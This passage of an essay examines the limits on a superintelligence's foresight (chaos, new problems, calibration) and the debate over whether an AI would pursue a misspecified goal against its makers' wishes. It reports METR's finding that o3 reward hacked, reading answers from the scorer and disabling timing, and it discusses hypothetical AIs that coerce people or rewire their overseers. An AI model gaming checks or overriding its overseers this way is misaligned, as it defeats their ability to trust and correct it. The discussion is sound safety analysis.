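KataGo is in some ways a poor model for a superintelligence, because it takes in only board positions. It cannot read the paper by Wang and colleagues, ask an amateur for advice, or wonder whether its judgement of rings is unreliable. A general agent could do all three. It could also read about every danger people have described, including the war between AI systems in Kokotajlo's essay on commitment races, and train adversaries against copies of itself to find where it fails.

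This is a strong reply to the worry that a superintelligence would never think of a danger that humans have published. It also suggests that weaker agents could improve a stronger one. If A could see B's answers and always recognise which of the two was right, it would solve 98 of the 100 problems on average instead of 95.

But A has to tell B's good answers from its bad ones. On 41 of the problems in the table above, only one of the two is right, and 38 times (about 93%) it is A. If A always trusted itself when they disagreed, it would do well, but it would lose the 3 correct answers that B could have contributed. An excellent doctor faces the same difficulty when worried relatives make dozens of mistaken suggestions and one of them correctly reports a dangerous allergy. The relatives' record gives her little reason to accept the report, so she has to judge the report itself.

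Some warnings are easy to judge. If a person points to the faulty line in a proof, an agent that missed the mistake may see it at once. Other warnings are about events that nobody can safely test, such as a war between AI systems. The agent must then rely on its own judgement, and whatever made it overlook the danger may also make it reject the warning. If KataGo could have received a warning that its ring was about to die, it would have evaluated the position, put its chance of winning above 99%, and continued playing as before.

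A second opinion helps only if it comes from an agent with different weaknesses, so asking another AI may not be enough. Many Go programs built independently by different teams misjudged rings just as KataGo did, and so did a transformer that Tseng and colleagues built to test whether another design would avoid the problem. Human amateurs judged the rings correctly, so people might remain useful as checkers for a far more capable agent, provided that it takes their objections seriously.

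A general agent's search for its own blind spots would probably work better than the nine rounds of training that Tseng and colleagues tried. Once it noticed that it kept losing with ring-shaped groups, it could describe the pattern and write a simple program to check for it, whereas KataGo had to learn from examples. But the search could still take a lot of computing power. In those nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. An agent rushing to get ahead of its rivals might stop early, and it would miss kinds of weakness it never thought to test for. Human warnings would not help it with problems that nobody has met.

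Before relying on an agent, researchers could test how well it uses warnings. They could give it true and false warnings about cases whose outcomes they know but it does not, and count how many of each it accepts. If the agent often rejected true warnings of some recognisable kind, people could predict its mistakes, so it would not be efficient in Yudkowsky's sense.

An agent can also understand a warning, accept that it might be true, and still go wrong by giving it too little weight. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units of whatever it values if a project went well and lose 1,000 in a disaster. People warn it of the disaster. The true probability is 5%, but the agent estimates 0.5%. By its own estimate, it would gain about 5 units on average, so it goes ahead. At the true probability, it would lose about 40 on average.

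## Limits on foresight from chaos and from new problems

An agent with no blind spots could still fail to foresee a disaster. Some systems magnify tiny differences so quickly that nobody can measure the systems precisely enough to predict their behavior for long. And an agent that tries something entirely new has no earlier attempts to learn from.

### How chaos limits prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask how close a superintelligence could come to this. They point out that a superintelligence may have little advantage over people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because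 it is too hard even for a superintelligence to do well. They argue that chaos makes many predictions this hard.

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the popular example of a butterfly in Argentina whose flapping causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In an identical world without the butterfly, there is no tornado. If the system follows exact laws, someone who knew its present state perfectly could predict it. But every measurement has some error, which soon grows large enough to make the prediction useless.

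The time before this happens is called the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is the horizon, δ (delta) is the uncertainty at the start, and Δ (capital delta) is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The Lyapunov exponent, λ (lambda), measures how fast uncertainty grows, and ln is the natural logarithm. Uncertainty grows exponentially, reaching δe^(λt) after a time t. It reaches Δ at time T, so solving δe^(λT) = Δ for T gives the formula.

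Because of the logarithm, making a measurement ten times more precise adds the same amount of time however precise it already was. Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. When a pinball hits a round disk, a slight difference in where it lands changes the angle of its bounce, and the difference widens as the ball travels to the next disk. AI Impacts estimates that the difference grows about five times per bounce. If we count time in bounces, λ is therefore ln 5, or about 1.6.

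An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across. After 12 bounces, an error of that size grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of the disks. By then a forecaster cannot predict which disk the ball will hit next, or whether it will hit one at all. The table shows how the horizon depends on the precision of the first measurement.

| Uncertainty in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
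|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | 16 |

Heninger slightly overstates the limit in concluding that predicting more than 12 bounces is impossible in principle, because nobody can locate a pinball more precisely than the width of an atom. Gravitational-wave detectors already register mirror movements far smaller than an atom, so a superintelligence might manage something similar with a pinball. But measuring 1,000 times more precisely would add only about 4 bounces to the prediction, and measuring a million times more precisely would add only 8 or 9.

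Some systems have a stricter limit on how far ahead they can be predicted. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* traces the butterfly effect to a 1972 talk by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz rather than, as is commonly believed, to the chaotic model with three equations he published in 1963. In that model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired by measuring precisely enough. This may not be possible for the atmosphere, because it contains eddies of every size and the small ones change faster than the large ones. An error in a small eddy soon spreads to larger ones, so measuring ever smaller eddies extends the forecast by less and less.

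In the simplest theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest eddy a forecaster can see extends the forecast by about 63% as much as the previous halving did. If the first halving added five days, infinitely many halvings would add only about 13.5 days in total. The real atmosphere is more complicated, but the theory shows how a forecaster with perfect instruments could still be limited to predicting a couple of weeks ahead.

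### Weather forecasts

Weather is probably the chaotic system that people have worked hardest to predict. Heninger and Johnson report that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when the historical average for the place and date is a better guide. Forecasts have improved at a steady rate for decades. Heninger and Johnson guess that the rate has been steady because exponentially more computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem.

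Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, also put the practical limit at about 10 days. They estimated that knowing the starting conditions ten times more precisely would extend forecasts by up to 5 days, and by much less for small events such as thunderstorms. By the formula above, a 5-day gain means that errors double every 1.5 days.

Meteorologists have since begun using AI models, which learn patterns from decades of past weather, whereas traditional models solve equations for the movement of air and heat. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular service in February 2025. The American weather agency, NOAA, followed in December and reported that its set of AI forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its traditional set. In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia released open models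 that forecast up to 15 days ahead. AI models need far less computing power than traditional ones, but they have extended useful forecasts by hours or days rather than months.

One experiment suggests that longer weather forecasts may be possible. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast until its forecasts matched what had happened. This cut the average error at 10 days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But Vonich and Hakim knew the later weather when they made the adjustments, which no forecaster does.

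GraphCast may also be less chaotic than the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023) tested a similar AI model in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* and found that it did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A long prediction horizon in such a model therefore does not prove that the real weather can be predicted that far ahead.

### What chaos leaves predictable

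In simple chaotic systems, forecasters can often predict the statistics even when they cannot predict individual events. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could find statistical patterns that people have missed.

They also describe systems in which even this fails. Some chaotic systems can settle into one of several quite different patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start, and in others the statistics drift unpredictably. An agent that has seen such a system in only one pattern might not know how often it produces disasters in another.

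Avoiding a disaster usually takes less information than predicting one. To build a sea wall, a town needs to know roughly how high a great storm could raise the water, but not which year the storm will come. So chaos is a weaker objection to the claim that a superintelligence would avoid disasters than to the claim that it would predict them.

### Steering instead of predicting

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that intelligent agents mostly steer the world rather than predict it. One pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Heninger agrees that professionals play this way. They catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and they avoid the parts of the table where it moves chaotically. A commenter on the forum version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* thought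 a capable agent should do exactly this, since it is foolish to get into avoidable situations that demand genius.

Another reader argued that chaos makes systems easier to steer, because when small differences grow into large ones, an agent can cause a large change with a small push. In the early 1980s, for example, NASA used small manoeuvres and the Moon's gravity to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft already in orbit with limited fuel, towards a comet.

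Steering needs much less precision than prediction if the agent can keep correcting its course. Suppose it wants to keep a pinball within 1 millimetre of a planned path and can nudge the ball after every bounce. Errors grow fivefold per bounce, so each nudge must bring the ball within 0.2 millimetres of that path. If the agent could push the ball only once, that push would have to be accurate to less than the width of an atom to keep the ball within 1 millimetre of the path for about 10 bounces.

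But as another commenter replied, this works "only with ongoing intervention". According to a wiki page by AI Impacts, an agent can control a chaotic system only if it can influence the system in the same ways as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and can do so faster than the Lyapunov time. Uncertainty grows by a factor of about 2.7 in this time, which equals 1/λ. If the agent in the example loses contact with the ball, its error of 0.2 millimetres grows to the size of a disk in 3 bounces.

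A superintelligence would therefore have most trouble with actions whose results it cannot monitor and correct. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. They could not recapture the toads, which spread across much of northern Australia. A superintelligence that released something self-replicating would face a similar problem unless it had also built a way to track and stop the copies.

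Other agents can also interfere with steering. One commenter observed that an opponent who watches a system closely and reacts quickly can cancel a push with much less intelligence than the push required. An opponent can also act at random. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will, in the long run, win about as often as a superintelligence that cannot see or influence the die.

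Chaos in the brain might protect people in the same way. According to Heninger and Johnson, single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or predictably. Nobody knows whether the brain amplifies disturbances from the scale of atoms to the scale of behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

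This would be limited protection. Con artists manipulate people without predicting their every thought, by adjusting their story as the victim reacts. A commenter who found the argument mildly reassuring suggested that someone could escape the influence of a weakly superintelligent system by staying in the countryside. That works only if the system can't reach the person there and the person decides to go.

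### Does intelligence have diminishing returns?

Some writers argue that a superintelligence would not be much more capable than people, because prediction has limits. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes their reasoning. They argue that to see further ahead, an agent must consider a rapidly growing number of possibilities and make exponentially more measurements, so beyond some point extra intelligence helps very little.

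Sotala accepts that the limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. Human brains face constraints unrelated to how useful intelligence is, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that brain cells use. It would be a strange coincidence if the returns to intelligence declined at just the level these constraints allow.

He also cites Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a given date. Tetlock called the best participants superforecasters. Each forecast received a Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probability given and what happened. On the project's version of the scale, 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Superforecasters were also more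 accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

Superforecasters tripled the forecasting horizon even though some of them spent only a few hours a day across many questions. Sotala infers that they did not consider vastly more factors than other people. They could not have reached the longer horizon if it had required exponentially more work. Most people's forecasts evidently fell well short of what the available information allowed.

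This is good evidence that it is possible to forecast better than the average forecaster, but weaker evidence about how much better than the best forecasters it is possible to be. Sotala also reports that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance for events 3 to 5 years away. Nobody knows whether that is because human affairs are chaotic or because people are bad at forecasting them.

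Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for every possibility. But a skilled player of almost any game cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move either, and still beats a novice by responding better as the game goes on. Sotala expects an AI to have this kind of advantage over people, but it applies only where the agent can act more than once, which steering also requires.

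### How well AI forecasts human events

Sotala wrote when AI could not yet forecast political events on its own, but researchers can now test his expectation. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which people and AI models forecast events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have read the answers.

The institute reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On ForecastBench's version of the scale, which differs from Tetlock's, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models had already overtaken the public. If they kept improving at the same rate, the institute expected them to catch up with superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

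AI systems have also competed against people in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament run by a forecasting website. A system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 an AI won the cup.

One tournament is a small sample, and its winner needs some luck. The scoring also rewards forecasters who keep their predictions up to date, and a program can check the news for every question every day without getting tired. An agent trying to avoid disasters would have the same advantage. But the questions usually concern events within the next few months, a period over which people already forecast fairly well. The results show that AI can match or beat people over that period, but not that anyone can forecast events ten years ahead.

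Tournament questions also cover only events that somebody has already thought of and described precisely. Sotala notes that superforecasters showed no ability to predict shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, though they could forecast how governments would respond once the attacks had happened. An agent that answers every question well may still fail to foresee an event that nobody asked about.

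### Learning through failure

Chaos limits foresight even when an agent understands a system perfectly. New problems limit it because the agent does not yet understand what it is dealing with. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a forum post from January 2025, argues that no level of intelligence would remove this difficulty. Its argument has four steps:

1. An agent learns skills by trying things and failing.
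2. However skilled it becomes, there is always a harder problem that it has not yet solved.
3. What it learned from earlier problems carries over only imperfectly to the harder one.
4. It is worst at judging its own chance of failure where it has least experience.

A superintelligence that keeps taking on harder problems would therefore keep making mistakes, some of which it would not foresee. The author thinks this makes superintelligence more dangerous. It could defeat humanity if it wanted to, and it might kill everyone by accident even if it did not. The author does not expect people to recognise such errors in time to prevent them.

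The first step depends on the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do things. Someone can read every book about swimming and still swallow water on the first attempt. A reader objected that facts reduce the number of failures a learner needs, which is why people have schools. The author agreed, but said most theoretical knowledge comes from somebody trying something and writing down what happened. An agent that wants to do something radically new has no such record to learn from.

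The reader answered that existing knowledge probably contains many discoveries that nobody has noticed. For example, in 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and that another set reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. Hardly anyone had read both. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment. A later clinical trial supported him, but doctors needed that trial to know whether he was right.

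Failures also need not happen in the real world. Sotala points out that chess players learn more from studying published games than from playing, and that the Go program AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. AlphaGo could practise against itself because the rules of Go describe the game completely. An AI that practised on its own model of human society would learn how the model behaved, but would need outside data to find out whether people behaved the same way. Sotala thinks recorded conversations and scientific papers would supply much of this data, but he expects physics to require new experiments.

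The second step is true in general, but an agent does not have to attempt every problem it could. One reader argued that taking over the world might require solving only problems that a person could solve with 1,000 years to think and 100 attempts, of which only one had to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%. Mistakes hardly matter to an agent with that many attempts. An agent that is content with what it has can also avoid many of the problems where a single failure would be fatal by not attempting them.

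### Can simulation replace trial?

In another reply to the post, a commenter proposed that a superintelligence would make its mistakes in a simulation of the world built up from atoms. The commenter argued that the agent would need surprisingly little data, because a simulation may contain millions of identical parts and the agent only has to learn the properties of each kind once. Every water molecule obeys the same laws, for example, so an agent that understands one has learned something about all of them.

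This is a good argument about the amount of data, but the agent would still have to do the calculation. An exact description of 300 quantum particles with two possible states each can require 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists use approximations instead, which often work very well. To know whether an approximation will work in a new situation, they normally compare it with an experiment. Quantum computers could store such states directly, but they would not show whether the laws in the simulation were complete.

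A simulation also contains only the laws its maker put into it. If the danger comes from undiscovered physics, every simulated experiment will look safe.

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares two predictions about nuclear weapons, one correct and one wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that it could not, and they were right. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that the main type of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

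The designers of Castle Bravo were experts using the best theory available, but one wrong assumption about lithium made their calculation badly wrong. A superintelligence would probably have checked that assumption. Still, the case shows why such a calculation can seem trustworthy to the person who made it, since the designers had no reason to simulate a reaction they did not think mattered.

The same commenter thought that mistakes would almost completely disappear above some very high level of intelligence, although the first general AI might be a good engineer but a bad strategist. This is plausible for problems of fixed difficulty, but an agent that keeps choosing harder ones may keep failing. An agent without rivals could avoid this by waiting until it was ready, but one in a race might have to act sooner.

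### Calibration on new problems

An agent can survive not knowing something if it is aware that it doesn't know. This makes the last step of the argument in *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* the most important. A calibrated agent is wrong about once in every 100 times it claims to be 99% sure.

Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration on new problems. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 predictions, each with 99% confidence. It gets 985 right out of 990 on familiar problems, but only 5 right out of 10 on new ones. Overall, it is right 99% of the time, which matches its stated confidence, even though it is right only half the time on new problems.

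More experience would correct this, but rare dangers require a great deal of it. If an agent has succeeded n times in a row, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000, about what an agent needs to survive 100 dangers reliably, would therefore take some 30,000 successes in a row. On the first attempt at anything, n is zero, so the agent has to rely on theory and on its record with problems it considers similar.

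Feedback matters just as much to human experts. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions and listed weather forecasters among those who perform well and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while analysts face a different situation each time and may never find out. An agent working on problems nobody has faced before is in a situation closer to the analyst's.

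Tests in 2025 showed that AI models could be poorly calibrated on questions at the edge of their knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of very hard academic questions and had models state their confidence in each answer. Most of the models it first tested got fewer than 10% right, and their stated confidence was typically off by more than 70 percentage points. These results exaggerate the problem, because the test included only questions that leading models had already failed to answer, which made low scores more likely.

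A model can know more than other models and still be poor at recognising what it doesn't know. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a test that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the questions correctly, more than any other model tested. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

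This may be partly due to training. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers end up rewarding models for guessing. If they are right, different scoring would make models more cautious, but it would help less with dangers that no test covers.

Agents can also notice that a situation is unfamiliar without understanding it. Sotala describes a firefighter who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. Water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He had not foreseen the collapse, but he knew what a kitchen fire should be like, and this one did not match. A superintelligence might be very good at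 noticing such mismatches. Noticing saved the firefighter because the warning signs came while he could still leave, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo learned of their mistake from the explosion.

### How errors change as models grow

More capable models make fewer mistakes on a given task, and the kind of mistakes they make may also change. Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same tasks many times and dividing the errors into bias and variance. Bias is error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when an archer always hits to the left of the target. Variance is error that changes between attempts, as when the arrows scatter. The researchers define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

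The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were generally more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but less coherent in several settings with harder tasks. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence. They expect some future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

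Incoherence can rise even as a model improves. If bias contributes 9 units of error and variance contributes 3, incoherence is 25%. If a better model reduces each to 1 unit, incoherence doubles to 50%, although total error falls from 12 units to 2. The results are therefore consistent with a superintelligence making few mistakes, but they suggest that those mistakes could be hard to predict, for the agent as well as for people, because the agent might handle the same situation correctly on most other attempts.

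Averaging several attempts reduces variance, so an agent could protect itself by considering a decision many times and comparing its answers. This works well for a calculation but less well for a long series of actions in the world, where each step changes the situation for the next and some cannot be undone.

### Low-competence failures

A March 2026 post by Ihor Kendiukhov discusses low-competence failures, which are disasters caused by the blunders of an AI or of the people responsible for it. People usually imagine an AI catastrophe as the result of a brilliant plan.

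*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a harmless example from OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. Because the raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model produced more and more of it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

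The model was good at what it was doing, and its training worked exactly as the code specified. An ordinary check would have caught the mistake, so preventing the failure did not require superhuman foresight. The people involved did not make that check before an automated process had acted on the mistake for hours.

Failures of this kind are most likely during takeoff, when AI systems may gain access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons before they have the judgement to use them safely. An early system that was well calibrated would have reason to refuse some tasks, and *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* suggests that an AI aware of its own fallibility might become reluctant to do what people ask. Its developers could easily mistake this caution for a fault and train it away.

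## Foreseeing an outcome and not counting it as bad

OpenAI's model with the reversed reward was far too simple to notice that its instructions had gone wrong. Many people expect that a superintelligence would notice and stop. They conclude that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to ruin the world by following a badly written instruction.

### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore defends this view in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* with an example from psychologist Gary Marcus. In 2012 Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore calls this AI the Maverick Nanny. Its programmers wanted it to make people happy, and it decides to do so by force. Loosemore says that if a person proposed the same plan, most people would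 think it a sign of insanity.

He argues that no superintelligence could behave like the Nanny:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, for example because its concepts are vague or because it had to cut a search short.
2. It would have overwhelming evidence that the drip plan was such an error, since its programmers would be telling it so.
3. It could carry on only if its design made it treat its conclusions as correct whatever the evidence. Loosemore calls this the doctrine of logical infallibility.
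4. It would then know that it was fallible while acting as though it were infallible, which is a contradiction.
5. An AI that tolerated this contradiction would have made similar errors throughout its development, so it could never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore predicts that an AI with this flaw would either stay too weak to threaten anyone or point out the contradiction and help its designers remove it. He thinks people believe in the Nanny because they imagine an AI that reasons by strict logic from a few explicit goals. He prefers designs in which many weak constraints act together, as he believes they do in human minds, so that no single badly worded goal can control what the AI does. He observed that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas there were about seven billion people with what he considers the other kind.

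The argument does not assume that the AI shares human values. Loosemore says he holds it only to ordinary standards of logical consistency.

### The dispute over tiny smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had made a similar argument earlier. In 2001 he proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

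Yudkowsky (2006) answered by email that a superintelligence could easily tell a human smile from a molecular smiley, but might not classify them as Hibbard hoped. An AI can tell two pictures apart by detecting any difference between them, but it needs a rule to decide which pictures count as happiness. Suppose its trainers label pictures of human smiles as happiness, and pictures of dogs, cats and boats as not happiness. The rule "a smiling human" fits every example, but so does "two eyes above an upturned curve". Only the second rule would count a molecular smiley as happiness, and the trainers can't tell from these examples which rule the AI has learned.

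He illustrated this with a well-known story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network the US Army wanted for detecting camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to detect clouds. This looks stupid only because the army wanted a tank detector, and learning to detect tanks from the same photographs would have looked just as stupid if it had wanted a cloud detector.

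Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* also describes an AI that learns exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles, and smiles are no longer a good sign of happiness. This example is stronger than the molecular smileys because Hibbard's objection about poor recognition doesn't apply.

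By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. He wanted the AI to keep learning to recognise human emotions instead of following a fixed rule, and in 2004 he had suggested that people's agreement should shape its definition of happiness. This would let people correct some early mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might then fill the galaxy with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

### Understanding without being moved

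Loosemore's critics made the same distinction between understanding people and wanting what they want. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of his essay, one commenter answered that nobody believes the doctrine. The Nanny would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now thought its goal was a mistake. It would carry on because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what its programmers wanted.

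Another commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise a quantity called B001. It discovers that its programmers would have preferred B002. The commenter asked why this discovery would make it switch goals, since the AI would use this fact, like any other, to find better ways of increasing B001.

People do something similar. Biologists know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but they still use contraception, because knowing the desire's evolutionary function doesn't make them want to serve it.

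The Nanny can therefore pursue its plan without thinking itself infallible, so the third premise fails. If an engineer warns it that the drip pumps will leak, it checks and repairs them, because leaks would reduce the happiness it is trying to produce. If the engineer says that nobody wants a drip, it believes him and locks the pump room to keep people out. It has understood both warnings. The fifth premise also loses its support, because the Nanny's indifference to what people want is no reason to expect it to be careless about pumps.

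Loosemore replied that he had invented the doctrine to describe an AI that sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence against that reading. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he was criticising, had readily agreed that such designs implied the doctrine. One reader noticed that Loosemore's description could fit two cases. An AI might do something foolish because it believed it was right, or it might see that the action was foolish and be compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore said he meant the second and saw no substantial difference. But the difference matters, because only the first AI has a false belief that its intelligence should have corrected.

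Loosemore's suggestion about design is more promising. Programmers could build an AI that treats its written goal as a fallible clue to what they meant and checks with them before it acts. The Nanny would then have to count their protests as evidence that its plan was failing by its own standard. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but he feared that an AI whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI wouldn't check with them first.

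Whether an approval check would work depends on how the programmers build it. An AI that may take no action without permission would have to ask first, but one that wants as many approvals as possible has a reason to rewire the programmers. The programmers have to build the right version before the AI is intelligent enough to help, and an AI that already has the wrong goal may not want to correct it.

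### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalises this point as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a superintelligence could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

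He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it does not show that the AI systems people build are likely to have harmful goals. It does mean that intelligence alone cannot guarantee good goals.

Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths raise the most serious objection. If such truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent would presumably discover them. If fully understanding a moral truth always motivates one to act on it, the agent would give up counting sand, just as it would give up a false belief about arithmetic.

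Bostrom's first reply comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, Bostrom adds, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral truths fully.

Bostrom compares such an agent to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays.

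A superintelligence would probably outperform the best humans in moral philosophy too, so the suggestion that an agent might lack a moral faculty is less convincing in its case. The objection then depends on whether knowing a moral truth is enough to make an agent follow it, and among people it often isn't. A swindler may know that fraud is wrong, and may use his knowledge of what honest people expect to gain their trust. If fully understanding that fraud is wrong includes being moved to avoid it, then the swindler doesn't fully understand, but an agent could lack that kind of understanding and still be extremely dangerous.

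The objection is also less reassuring than it seems, because a superintelligence that did discover moral truths and follow them might conclude that people have no right to most of the planet. Anyone who expects moral discovery to protect humanity has to assume that the truths are favourable to us.

### Two questions about the word "intelligent"

Loosemore would not accept Bostrom's definition of intelligence. He complains that redefining the word lets researchers apply it to a system that any ordinary person would call broken. His critics care more about what the system would do than what to call it.

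The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. In the comments, Loosemore granted that with some kinds of planning mechanism "you absolutely would get" the behaviour his opponents describe. He wasn't worried, because he thought such an AI would constantly behave incoherently and never learn enough to outsmart humanity. This claim is about what the system could do, and it can be stated without the word "intelligent". Loosemore has to show that an AI which disregards its makers' intentions will also be bad at the skills it needs to defeat them.

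### What language models have changed

In 2015 people could argue about this only by using hypothetical machines as examples. Language models now follow instructions written in ordinary language and can usually explain what the person giving them meant. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, by Matthew Barnett, considers whether GPT-4's apparent grasp of human directions and moral constraints should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues think alignment is easier than they once did. Barnett stresses that he isn't claiming they predicted AI would fail to understand human values.

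This progress helps with one part of the problem. Hibbard had to propose facial expressions as a stand-in for happiness, whereas a developer today can ask a model whether a plan would make people happy and get a sensible answer. The model may still not act on that answer.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives clear examples of this gap. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

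On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

These failures were concentrated in certain tasks. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but on one task from another set, where it could see the whole scoring program, it cheated in every run. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR says models may have treated the tasks as games that allowed unconventional solutions.

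A model's answer afterwards does not prove that it represented the user's intention when it acted. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) examined the internal activity of smaller models just before they replied to people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Kwon trained a probe, a simple program that reads this activity, to tell whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. The probe was right every time in all six models, including on phrasings absent from its training data.

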